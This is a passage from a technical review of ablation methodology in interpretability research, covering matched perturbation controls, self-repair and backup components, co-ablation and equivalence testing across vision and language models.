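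Kousar and Zia match the size of the ablation's change exactly by building their controls from that change. Let $x$ be a block's output for one image and $\bar{x}$ its mean over the reference images. Mean ablation adds $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the output. The shuffled control adds $\Pi\Delta$, where $\Pi$ puts the channels in a random order, and the sign-flip control adds $S\Delta$, where $S$ multiplies each channel by $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Each shuffle or sign pattern is fixed across all images and tokens. Both controls preserve the length of the change, $\lVert \Pi\Delta\rVert = \lVert S\Delta\rVert = \lVert\Delta\rVert$.

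With four channels, $x = (5, 1, 2, 0)$ and $\bar{x} = (2, 2, 2, 1)$, the three interventions could look like this:

| Intervention | Vector added | Resulting output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean ablation | (−3, 1, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 2, 1) |
| Shuffled control | (1, 0, 1, −3) | (6, 1, 3, −3) |
| Sign-flip control, first and last channels flipped | (3, 1, 0, −1) | (8, 2, 2, −1) |

Mean ablation makes the output the same for every image, whereas the output after shuffling still varies with the image because the control adds a vector to the original $x$ without removing it. The sign-flip control removes information from about half the channels, which makes it a weaker contrast to mean ablation. Channels that keep their sign end up at their mean, as in the ablation, while a flipped channel ends up at $2x - \bar{x}$, twice as far from its mean as before. Kousar and Zia use the sign-flip control to check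 the shuffled control, not to replace it.

The content effect of block $b$, in percentage points, is

$$C_b = 100 \times (\text{accuracy under the control} - \text{accuracy under the ablation})$$

averaged over ten shuffles. This equals the damage from the ablation minus the damage from the control, so a positive value means that the ablation hurts more than an equally large push. A block that costs 0.1 points is unlikely to have a content effect of 1 point, however, so raw content effects make models with small damage look as if their blocks had no content. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculate a content share $R$ for each model, which is the square root of a ratio:

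$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_b K_b}{\sum_b d_b^2}, \qquad \text{where } K_b = C_b^2 - v_b, \text{ or zero if that is negative}$$

Here $d_b$ is the damage from ablating block $b$, $v_b$ is the sampling variance of $C_b$, and $K_b$ is the noise-corrected squared content effect. Without the correction, squaring would turn random noise of either sign into apparent content. A share of 0 means the controls reproduce the damage of every block, and a share of 1 means content effects are as large as the damage.

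### Results for five image models

Kousar and Zia tested three sizes of MambaVision on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They also tested two attention-only models, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, as positive controls to show that the method can detect content effects where they exist. DeiT-Small keeps the same resolution throughout, whereas Swin-T reduces it in stages, as MambaVision does.

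| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Blocks where the ablation was significantly worse | Blocks where the control was significantly worse | Largest content effect, ignoring sign | Content share in accuracy (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.31) |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 1 of 12 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.42 (0.25 to 0.61) |
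| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 (0.00 to 0.46) |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 6 of 12 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.24 (0.22 to 0.26) |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 5 of 12 | 2 | 8.75 | 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94) |

In MambaVision-T, the damage from an arbitrary disturbance largely predicts how the blocks rank by ablation damage, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The average content effect over its 12 blocks is −0.016 points, well within the margin of 0.10 that Kousar and Zia fixed before the main runs. Such averages can mislead because positive and negative effects cancel. Swin-T averages only +0.07, even though eight of its blocks have significant effects.

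**Block L2B4** is the first attention block in the third stage of MambaVision-T. Ablating it causes a 1.13-point drop, the largest for any block, so it would rank as the most important in an ordinary profile. But the shuffled control causes a 1.29-point drop, which gives a content effect of −0.16 (95% interval −0.30 to −0.00), and the sign-flip control causes a 1.35-point drop. Neither difference from ablation is significant after correction for testing 12 blocks, and neither suggests that losing this block's content does more harm than an arbitrary disturbance.

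L2B4 also receives the largest perturbation in the model, about 0.30 times the length of the residual stream. Among the attention blocks, damage from the control rises almost exactly in line with the relative size of the perturbation. Damage also depends on the block's position. L2B5, an attention block, and L2B1, a state-space block, both receive perturbations of about 0.19, but ablating L2B5 does 0.58 points of damage and ablating L2B1 does 0.08. L2B4 therefore shows the most damage in the profile because it receives a large perturbation at a position where the model is sensitive to one.

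To check whether accuracy was too coarse a measure, Kousar and Zia also measured the rank of the correct class among all 1,000. The average of $\log(1 + \text{rank})$, which is 0 when the correct class comes first, rose by 0.0238 under the ablation, 0.0235 under shuffling and 0.0229 under sign flips. The controls therefore did about as much damage as the ablation on this finer measure too. L2B4 may still compute something useful, since other blocks may supply the same information when it is missing, and removing all the attention blocks together did far more damage than the matching controls.

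Kousar and Zia caution against concluding that MambaVision's blocks carry less content than those of other models. Lost content accounts for 0.20 of MambaVision-T's small accuracy damage, close to the 0.24 for Swin-T. MambaVision differs mainly in that losing any one block does little harm. The shares for rank are further apart, at 0.06 and 0.16 for the two smaller MambaVision models and 0.37 for Swin-T.

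DeiT-Small's much higher share of 0.91 depends heavily on its first layer, where the control did more damage than the ablation (10.1 points against 1.4). Because the formula squares $C_b$, a block like this raises the share just as much as one whose content mattered. Leaving that layer out of both sums, using the published figures for each layer, lowers the share to about 0.46. DeiT-Small still has clear content effects, including one of 4.2 points in its second layer, but the contrast with MambaVision is smaller than 0.91 suggests. Reporting every block's signed content effect alongside $R$ makes comparisons between families easier to interpret.

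A single shuffle can give a misleading estimate of the content effect. With one shuffle, three blocks of MambaVision-B seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points, but with ten shuffles these fell to between 0.00 and 0.09. The content effect of Swin-T's first block fell from 1.65 to 0.32 points. Even ten shuffles may be too few for that block, because the damage varied between shuffles with a standard deviation of 1.32 points. The average of ten therefore has a standard error of about $1.32/\sqrt{10} = 0.42$ points, which is larger than the remaining effect. The block is one of six counted as significant for Swin-T, but its published interval, 0.08 to 0.57, reflects only the sampling of images.

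Content effects also depend on the inputs. The first state-space block in MambaVision-T's third stage had a content effect of +0.08 points on clean images and +4.07 on 10,000 images with added noise. L2B4's effect went from −0.16 to −4.02. Kousar and Zia used the means from clean images in the noise test too, so mismatched reference values may account for part of the change.

### Whether shuffled perturbations are too unnatural

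Shuffling can move a large value into a channel that is normally small, producing an output the network never received in training. That could make the control too harsh. If the two sources of damage simply add up, then

$$C = \text{content lost} + (\text{disturbance from the ablation} - \text{disturbance from the control})$$

and an unusually disruptive control can cancel a real loss of content. DeiT-Small's first layer shows that this can happen, since the control did 8.7 points more damage than the ablation. A content effect near zero is therefore good evidence of missing content effects only if the control is about as disruptive as the ablation's own push.

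Kousar and Zia checked this for MambaVision-T with sign flips, which leave every channel's magnitude unchanged. If misplaced large values had inflated the damage from shuffling, sign flips should have done noticeably less damage. The blocks ranked similarly under the two controls (a correlation of 0.91), and the average content effect was −0.005 points with sign flips, almost the same as before. Sign flips did less damage than shuffling in two late attention blocks, which made the small content effects there clearer.

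The channel sizes explain much of this pattern. In the attention blocks of the third stage, the largest output channel is 5 to 9 times the size of the median one. But most of that excess is constant and cancels in $\bar{x} - x$. The largest channel of the perturbation is therefore only about twice the median, so shuffling moves no very large values. In the last stage, the ratio for the perturbation is 7 to 13, and shuffling was usually harsher than flipping signs. Researchers can calculate this ratio before running any control. It is especially useful for language models, where a few channels can be very large.

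Kousar and Zia's resampling runs test the objection differently, by inserting real outputs. The resulting ranking of blocks closely agrees with the one from mean ablation, again with L2B4 first, which suggests that unnatural vectors do not cause the fragile positions. However, resampling cannot estimate the content effect, because it removes the current image's information just as the ablation does and is not matched in size.

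Both synthetic controls also break the correlations between channels, and equally large changes to an activation can have very different effects depending on their direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured this in six language models from different families in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant, then recorded how far the activation near the end of the network moved. In Gemma 2 9B, rotating towards a direction for wealth or gender had more effect than rotating equally far towards a random direction. On one measure, sensitivity differed between directions by a factor of up to about 70. Ablating a head that writes along a sensitive direction could therefore have more effect than a shuffled control even if the task does not need the head's information. Kousar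 and Zia acknowledge that their measure would count such sensitivity as content.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use a stricter control that could be adapted to ablation. They average the differences between the activations of 30 random pairs of texts. The resulting vector has the correlations of real activations but no shared concept. To control for the ablation of a head, a researcher could build such a vector from the head's own outputs, scale it to the length of $\Delta$ for each prompt and add it in the same place. In OLMo 2, both changes should be made after the output norm, so that the norm does not alter their matched lengths.

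A control can also share some of the information under test. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where rewording a multiple-choice question made Qwen3-32B answer it wrongly. They tried to correct the answer by shifting one layer's attention output towards its value for the original wording, and compared this with equally large shifts in other directions.

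| Direction of the shift | Answers repaired |
| --- | --- |
| Towards the original wording of the same question | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Taken from a different question with the same answer letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
| Random | 0 of 148 |

If random directions were the only control, the whole 43% would seem to depend on the particular question. The directions from other questions suggest that information about the answer letter could account for a few of the repairs, but not most. The percentages are rough because the 37 failures come from only 23 original questions in one model. A matched control would also work for the Anna and Paul prompts. Replacing a head's output with its output from another prompt whose answer is also "Paul" preserves the answer but changes the rest of the sentence. If that does as much damage as inserting an output from a prompt with different names, the damage does not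 show that the head carries the name.

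## Testing whether other components hide the damage

A model that relies heavily on a few components can still have a flat ablation profile if other components compensate for the one removed. This can happen even when the researcher ablates the right component, chooses a sensible replacement and metric, and runs matched controls. The profile correctly shows that the model loses little from each ablation, but it doesn't show how much the intact model uses each component.

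Suppose components A and B both signal the right answer, with strengths $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, and the model's performance is

$$f = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

If both signals have full strength, the ablations give:

| Components left | $a$ | $b$ | Performance | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

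Removing either component alone does not affect performance, but removing both eliminates it. The single-component drops are therefore 0 and 0, the same as for two components that never do anything. A weaker version of this effect appears when both signals have half strength. Performance starts at 0.75. Removing one component lowers it by 0.25, and removing both lowers it by 0.75, which is 1.5 times the sum of the separate drops.

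In this example, B's output stays the same when A is ablated, so the two components are redundant. In self-repair, later components change their output after the ablation and offset part of the damage. Both can flatten a profile, but they require different tests.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much the logit of the model's original top answer fell.

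McGrath and colleagues compared two versions of this drop. The total effect is the ordinary ablation effect, with later components able to change their outputs in response. The direct effect is the drop if every later component kept its pre-ablation output, so that the model lost only what the sublayer adds to the answer's logit. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

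In their examples, ablating an attention layer made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it had in the intact model. Several late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. A sublayer that contributed 1.0 to the logit would therefore have an ablation effect of only about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the size of the compensation.

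Wang and colleagues (2022) found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout during training produced them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though it may strengthen it.

### Self-repair of single heads

Ablating a whole attention layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated one head at a time on general text in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. They used up to a million tokens per model, and for each head they examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. With effects written as damage, their measure is

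$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but the amount differed between heads and varied greatly between tokens for the same head. On some tokens, later components overcompensated, and the model predicted better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all this and identified two that contribute.

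**Final normalisation.** Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ that is proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The scale falls to $S'$, and the model enlarges everything that remains. Let $\ell$ be the right token's logit, measured relative to the average logit, and $D$ the head's direct effect. If nothing else changes, the logit after zero ablation is

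$$\ell' = \frac{S}{S'}(\ell - D)$$

With $\ell = 15$, $D = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit after ablation is $1.02 \times 14.5 = 14.79$. It falls by only 0.21, although the direct effect was 0.5 and no other component has responded. The rescaling acts in proportion to the score, so the amount of damage it hides depends on the metric. If the same head adds 0.5 to a logit difference of 4, the score falls to $1.02 \times 3.5 = 3.57$, a loss of 0.43, and the normalisation hides much less of the damage.

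For one head of Pythia 160M, the scale shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers normalisation offsets an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because they capped each token's share between 0 and 100%, and because elsewhere they describe it as a share of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount.

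Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron that reads the head's output adds $-0.7x$. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ even though the head's direct effect was $x$. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons of this kind often do much of the compensating. In Llama 7B, the strongest of the final MLP's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of a chosen head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that compensate vary with the text. For one head of Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

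### Ablation as a dose

In the example of $x$ and $-0.7x$, the neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation, with no special response to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works this way. On their account, later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and ablation releases that opposition.

A single ablation can't test this claim because it only compares the model with and without the component. A unit that switches on when a signal disappears and a unit that responds in proportion to the signal could give the same two measurements. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps. They asked Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model,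 they found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the other statement.

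Ordinary ablations can give doses far from 0. Suppose the neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so that $m = 4$. Zero ablation then has a dose of −4 on the true statement, which reverses and exaggerates the signal, and +4 on the false one, which exaggerates the signal without reversing it. Inserting 4 would give a dose of 0 on both. Mean ablation comes close to this on average, but the dose can still be large for pairs with a small $\Delta$. The same script could therefore give two families very different doses.

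Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later directions, such as single neurons or fixed directions in a head's output, contributed to the verdict at each dose. Their proposed law is a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}$ is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and $\gamma$ is the gain. Directions with a negative gain are "counterweights", and those with a positive gain are "relays". Take a counterweight with $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$:

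| Dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution to the verdict | −1.00 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

In Gemma, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the experiment weakened and then reversed the core's signal. The half doses show that the neuron responds steadily throughout. A researcher who saw only doses +1 and 0 might conclude that it had switched from harming the verdict to supporting it.

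Of the 81 directions, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the direction's range of response, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence against sudden switching on this task, but the response may not be exactly straight, since other smooth curves could fit five doses between −1 and +1. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, and Ahmad and colleagues don't claim that it is linear there.

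On the older account, a backup is dormant until the ablation activates it. The dose account is similar, because its line allows for a unit that contributes nothing in the intact model. With $\text{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, the contribution is 0 at a dose of +1 and 1 at a dose of 0. The dose account adds that this unit would respond in proportion even to a slight weakening of the signal. Both accounts predict that a single ablation will understate the importance of the core.

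The account might also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because each prompt receives its own dose. But Ahmad and colleagues tested one true-or-false task at a single answer token. They chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other directions. Ordinary text has no matched partner with the opposite answer, so the dose is undefined for most of the tokens in the earlier study. Outside this task, the main support comes from the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

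### Comparing direct and total effects

A researcher can calculate direct and total effects from the same ablation runs, and together they narrow down why a profile is flat.

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Small | Later components offset the loss |
| Small | Large | The component works mainly through later components |
| Large | Large | Little net compensation |
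| Small | Small | The prompts don't need the component, or another component supplies the same information |

Early layers in Chinchilla had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so a direct-effect profile can't simply replace an ablation profile. Only components at the final token can add to the answer's logit directly. A head that marks the second "Anna" as a repeated name acts at an earlier token, so it has no direct effect, however much the answer depends on it.

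The difference between the two effects also combines changes that can cancel out. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct answer's logit, a later head that depends on it adds 0.5, and a later neuron that responds to the first head subtracts 0.5. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by 1.0, which equals its direct effect, so the test detects no compensation even though the neuron offset half of the head's direct contribution.

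Freezing the normalisation statistics isolates the passive part of self-repair. The researcher records the scale at every normalisation step in the intact run and reuses it in the ablated run. Rushing and Nanda suggest this as a way to keep the model closer to its normal state. In families that also normalise sublayer outputs, those scales need freezing too. A comparison should report results with and without freezing, because the real model rescales when a component is ablated.

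The share of compensation due to normalisation depends on the experiment. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda suggest. The studies used different tasks and components. Also, zeroing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, but swapping in a value from a partner statement may not.

### Removing pairs and groups

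Direct effects don't reveal redundancy if A and B both feed a later component that produces the answer. Both then have a direct effect of zero and a total effect of zero. Removing them together does reveal it, and the interaction term measures the extra damage:

$$I_{AB} = \text{effect}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{effect}(A) - \text{effect}(B)$$

In the two-carrier example, $I_{AB} = 1 - 0 - 0 = 1$. But if a third component C carried the same signal, removing any pair would still cause no damage, so pairwise tests would miss all three.

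The metric can also make a joint ablation appear to do more damage than the separate ablations added together. Suppose the right answer leads by a logit difference of 3, and two ablations each lower it by 2 without interacting. The model still answers correctly after either ablation alone, but not after both. Accuracy drops only under the joint ablation, as it would if the components were redundant, even though the losses in logit difference are additive, so group ablations scored by accuracy need a control for this effect.

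Kousar and Zia supply one for MambaVision. Ablating all six attention blocks of the smallest model at once lowered accuracy by 20.58 percentage points, 6.96 times the sum of the single-block losses. They compared this with the effect of size-matched shuffled perturbations applied to all six blocks together. In the real ablation, changes from different blocks may point the same way and add up, but shuffling each block separately removes this alignment. Six aligned changes of length 1 have a combined length of 6, compared with $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ if they are perpendicular. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that used the same shuffle for all blocks in a stage, which preserves their alignment.

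| Intervention on all six attention blocks | Accuracy lost (points) | Multiple of the summed single-block losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real ablation | 20.58 | 6.96 |
| Shuffled, separate shuffles | 4.22 | 1.36 |
| Shuffled, alignment preserved | 7.81 | 2.52 |

Each multiple compares the group with single-block runs of the same kind. The aligned control shows that disturbance alone can make damage more than additive, but it does not account for 12.77 points (95% interval 12.45 to 13.09). The attention blocks therefore jointly carry information that ablating them one at a time barely reveals. The six state-space blocks showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a loss of 3.90 points under ablation and 1.80 under the aligned control.

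Pairs gave much weaker evidence. Of the 66 possible pairs of blocks, nine lost significantly more when ablated together than when ablated separately. All nine were pairs of one type, and seven were neighbours. Kousar and Zia ran the aligned control on the four strongest pairs, and it reproduced most of the extra damage. Only the pair L2B4 and L2B5 still lost significantly more under real ablation, by 0.84 points. If they had used only separate shuffles, all four pairs would have appeared to lose shared content.

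### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes 10,296 ablations, and larger groups quickly become impossible to test exhaustively. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, reduce the work by starting from components already known to matter. They remove this primary set $S$ and look for heads whose own ablation effect grows as a result:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated, with } S \text{ already removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated, with } S \text{ present})$$

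$\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change that ablating $u$ makes to the logits. If $v_t$ is the change for token $t$ and $p_t$ the intact model's probability for that token, then on one prompt

$$\mathcal{E} = \sum_t p_t (v_t - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t$$

This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by how likely each token was, so unlikely tokens count for little and a constant added to every logit has no effect. In the two-carrier example, with A as the primary set, B's effect grows from 0 to 1, while an irrelevant component's effect stays at 0. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual components in the intact model can fail to distinguish these two cases.

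Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three main heads that copy the right name to the output and eight backup heads. Removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were already contributing before the ablation, and their response grew as the researchers removed more of the main heads. This gradual response fits the dose account better than a sudden switch would.

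The next table shows how well different scores separated the eight backups from the remaining 141 heads. AUC is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random head from the rest, so 0.5 is chance.

| How the heads were ranked | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Best score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the three main heads | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect after removing them | 0.941 |
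| Growth in effect, with normalisation frozen | 0.983 |
| Growth in effect after removing three other heads, matched for damage | 0.40 |

The score of 0.758 comes from a control that measures effects with the same formula for $\mathcal{E}$ but doesn't subtract the effect in the intact model. The improvement to 0.941 therefore comes from comparing the two states, not from a better way of measuring logit changes. The last row tests whether removing any three heads would expose the backups. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the main set in depth, damage and size of logit change. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups.

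A high rank doesn't prove that a head compensates, so Gong and colleagues also removed the three main heads while holding eight others at their outputs from the intact model, which kept those eight from responding. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads fixed lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.03 for the eight heads chosen by the 0.758 control. Random sets averaged 0.27 but varied widely.

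The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In eight other models, adding the heads chosen by co-ablation to a circuit for repeated text always worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. The results also depend on which heads the researcher removes first. If heads A, B and C all carry the same signal and the researcher starts by removing only A, then removing B as well has no effect because C remains. If the researcher knows the main heads in Pythia but not in OLMo, a search for backups will probably find more in Pythia.

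### Patching and ablation can disagree without repair

Researchers sometimes suspect self-repair when patching a component changes the model's answer but ablating it doesn't. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that the two methods can disagree even if no component responds to another.

In the simplest version of the construction, a model adds the outputs of two components and answers "A" if the sum is positive and "B" if it is negative. Each component outputs 1 on one prompt and −½ on another. The sums are 2 and −1, so the model answers "A" to the first prompt and "B" to the second. The researcher then intervenes on one component during the second prompt:

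| Intervention | Outputs | Sum | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −½, −½ | −1 | B |
| Patch in the value from the first prompt | 1, −½ | ½ | A |
| Ablate with zero | 0, −½ | −½ | B |

Patching moves the sum by 3/2, the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts. Ablation moves it by 1/2, the size of the component's output on the second prompt. The margin is 1, so patching either component changes the answer but ablating either one doesn't. The other component stays at −1/2 in both cases.

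This is an idealised model with a linear readout, and it doesn't show how often such cases occur in language models. But it does show that a gap between patching and ablation can't be treated as a measurement of self-repair. A comparison that patches heads in one family and zeroes them in another could find a difference for this reason alone.

### Unequal compensation across families

Compensation that removes the same share of every effect lowers a profile without changing its shape. Compensation that differs between layers can create or hide a peak. Suppose the layers of two families make identical contributions, but later components in family A offset 80% of the loss at layer 3:

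| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution in both families | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ablation effect in A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ablation effect in B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both intact models rely on layer 3 equally, but A compensates better when it is removed. A reader of the profiles would wrongly conclude that B concentrates the function and A spreads it out. This difference in robustness may matter to someone who wants to prune the models, but it is not a difference in where the function is located.

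Compensation can also make profiles look alike. The last layers have few components after them to offset a loss, so their effects may stand out in both families regardless of which layers contribute most. And if one family concentrates a function in a layer whose loss other components can offset, while another spreads it across layers, both can have flat profiles.

Comparing the effects of removing single components can understate a contrast, as it does in MambaVision. In the smallest model, the losses from removing single blocks add up to 2.96 points for attention and 1.06 for state-space blocks, a ratio of 2.8. When Kousar and Zia removed each group of blocks at once, the ratio was 5.3. Attention blocks always follow state-space blocks within a stage of this model, so depth could account for some of the difference between the two types.

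To show that one family distributes a function more widely, a researcher therefore needs to ablate groups of components in both families, with aligned controls, and measure direct effects where the components write to the final token. A researcher can't use one family's compensation rate to correct another's profile, because Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varied between heads in the same model and, for the same head, between tokens.

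## Deciding whether a profile is flat or two profiles are alike

After these controls, a researcher has a list of effects for each model and must then decide whether a profile is flat or two profiles are alike. Both are claims that some difference is small. An ordinary significance test cannot establish this, because noisy data also produce non-significant results.

### What a non-significant difference can miss

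When two layers don't differ significantly, it helps to calculate the smallest difference that the test would usually have found. In a paired design, the researcher ablates each layer on the same $n$ prompts and subtracts one effect from the other, prompt by prompt. If these differences have a standard deviation of $s$, their average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest true difference that the test detects 80% of the time (80% power) is

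$$(1.96 + 0.84)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{2.8\,s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An average difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of experiments to reach that threshold, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With $s = 1$ nat and $n = 100$ prompts, the smallest detectable difference is therefore 0.28 nats. The effects in the flat model B from the first section span only 0.2 nats, so a test of its two most different layers would fail to detect the difference about half the time. Comparing all 15 pairs of its six layers requires a stricter threshold, which raises the smallest detectable difference to about 0.38 nats.

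Noise can also differ between families. If $s$ is 1 nat in one family and 3 in another, a true gap of 0.5 nats between two layers will almost certainly be significant in the first, but has only a 39% chance of being significant in the second. A reader could then conclude that the second family has the flatter profile, although the gap is the same in both. It's better to test the difference between the families directly than to compare the results of two separate significance tests.

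Very large samples don't always solve the problem. Kousar and Zia used 50,000 images, but their published intervals for single blocks of MambaVision-T imply that the smallest detectable content effect (damage beyond what an equally large disturbance causes) was about 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points, before correcting for testing 12 blocks. For each of three blocks, the total damage from ablation was no more than about 0.12 points, so we can conclude little from a non-significant content effect there.

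### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, the researcher has to show that an effect is smaller than a stated margin. The researcher sets the margin before seeing the results, because afterward it is always possible to find one that fits. Kousar and Zia set a margin of 0.10 percentage points for the content effect averaged over a model's blocks. They did so after a pilot with one shuffle per block and before the main runs, which used ten per block.

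They based this margin on how much the control varied. Across the ten shuffles, the control's damage to a single block of MambaVision-T had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.08 points, and for the median block the most and least harmful shuffles differed by 0.17 points. An effect below 0.10 points is therefore smaller than the difference a new shuffle can easily make. The margin is also about 30% of the average damage per block. Variation between training seeds would also have been useful for judging the margin, but only one checkpoint exists for each model size.

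This reasoning is somewhat generous because it uses the spread of single blocks to justify a margin for an average over 12 blocks, which varies less. When computed from one shuffle at a time, that average ranged only from −0.049 to +0.014.

The next step is to estimate the effect and calculate its 90% interval. Kousar and Zia did this by resampling images and got an interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points. Both ends lie inside the ±0.10 margin, so the average content effect counts as equivalent to zero. It would also count as equivalent with a margin of ±0.05.

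The procedure uses a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because it combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One test must reject an effect of −0.10 or lower, and the other must reject an effect of +0.10 or higher. Both reject exactly when the 90% interval lies within the margin.

The same procedure can compare two layers. With a margin of 0.3 nats, the possible outcomes include:

| 90% interval for the difference (nats) | Conclusion |
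| --- | --- |
| −0.10 to 0.20 | Equivalent |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Equivalent, although the difference is probably not zero |
| −0.20 to 0.60 | Undecided |
| 0.40 to 0.90 | Different by more than the margin |

A researcher can call a whole profile flat only if the interval for every pair of layers lies inside the margin. This rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because one failure blocks the claim, but it needs a lot of data. Even if two layers have equal effects, the test has 80% power only when the margin is at least $2.93\,s/\sqrt{n}$. With $s = 1$ nat, a margin of 0.1 nats requires about 860 prompts for one pair, and more for all pairs to pass together.

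An average over blocks can fall within the margin even when individual blocks do not, because effects of opposite sign cancel. Judging by the published intervals, only two or three of MambaVision-T's 12 blocks would individually fall within the 0.10 margin. Swin-T has eight significant blocks, yet the 90% interval for its average is +0.02 to +0.12, which extends only slightly beyond the margin.

The choice between an absolute and a relative margin can reverse a comparison. Kousar and Zia added a relative test, which a model passes if content effects account for less than a quarter of its squared damage. MambaVision-S, where ablating blocks does little damage, passes the absolute test but fails the relative one. Swin-T does the reverse, though it fails the absolute test only narrowly. They chose the relative margin after the main analysis, in response to reviewers, and treat it as descriptive.

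### How averaging flattens a profile

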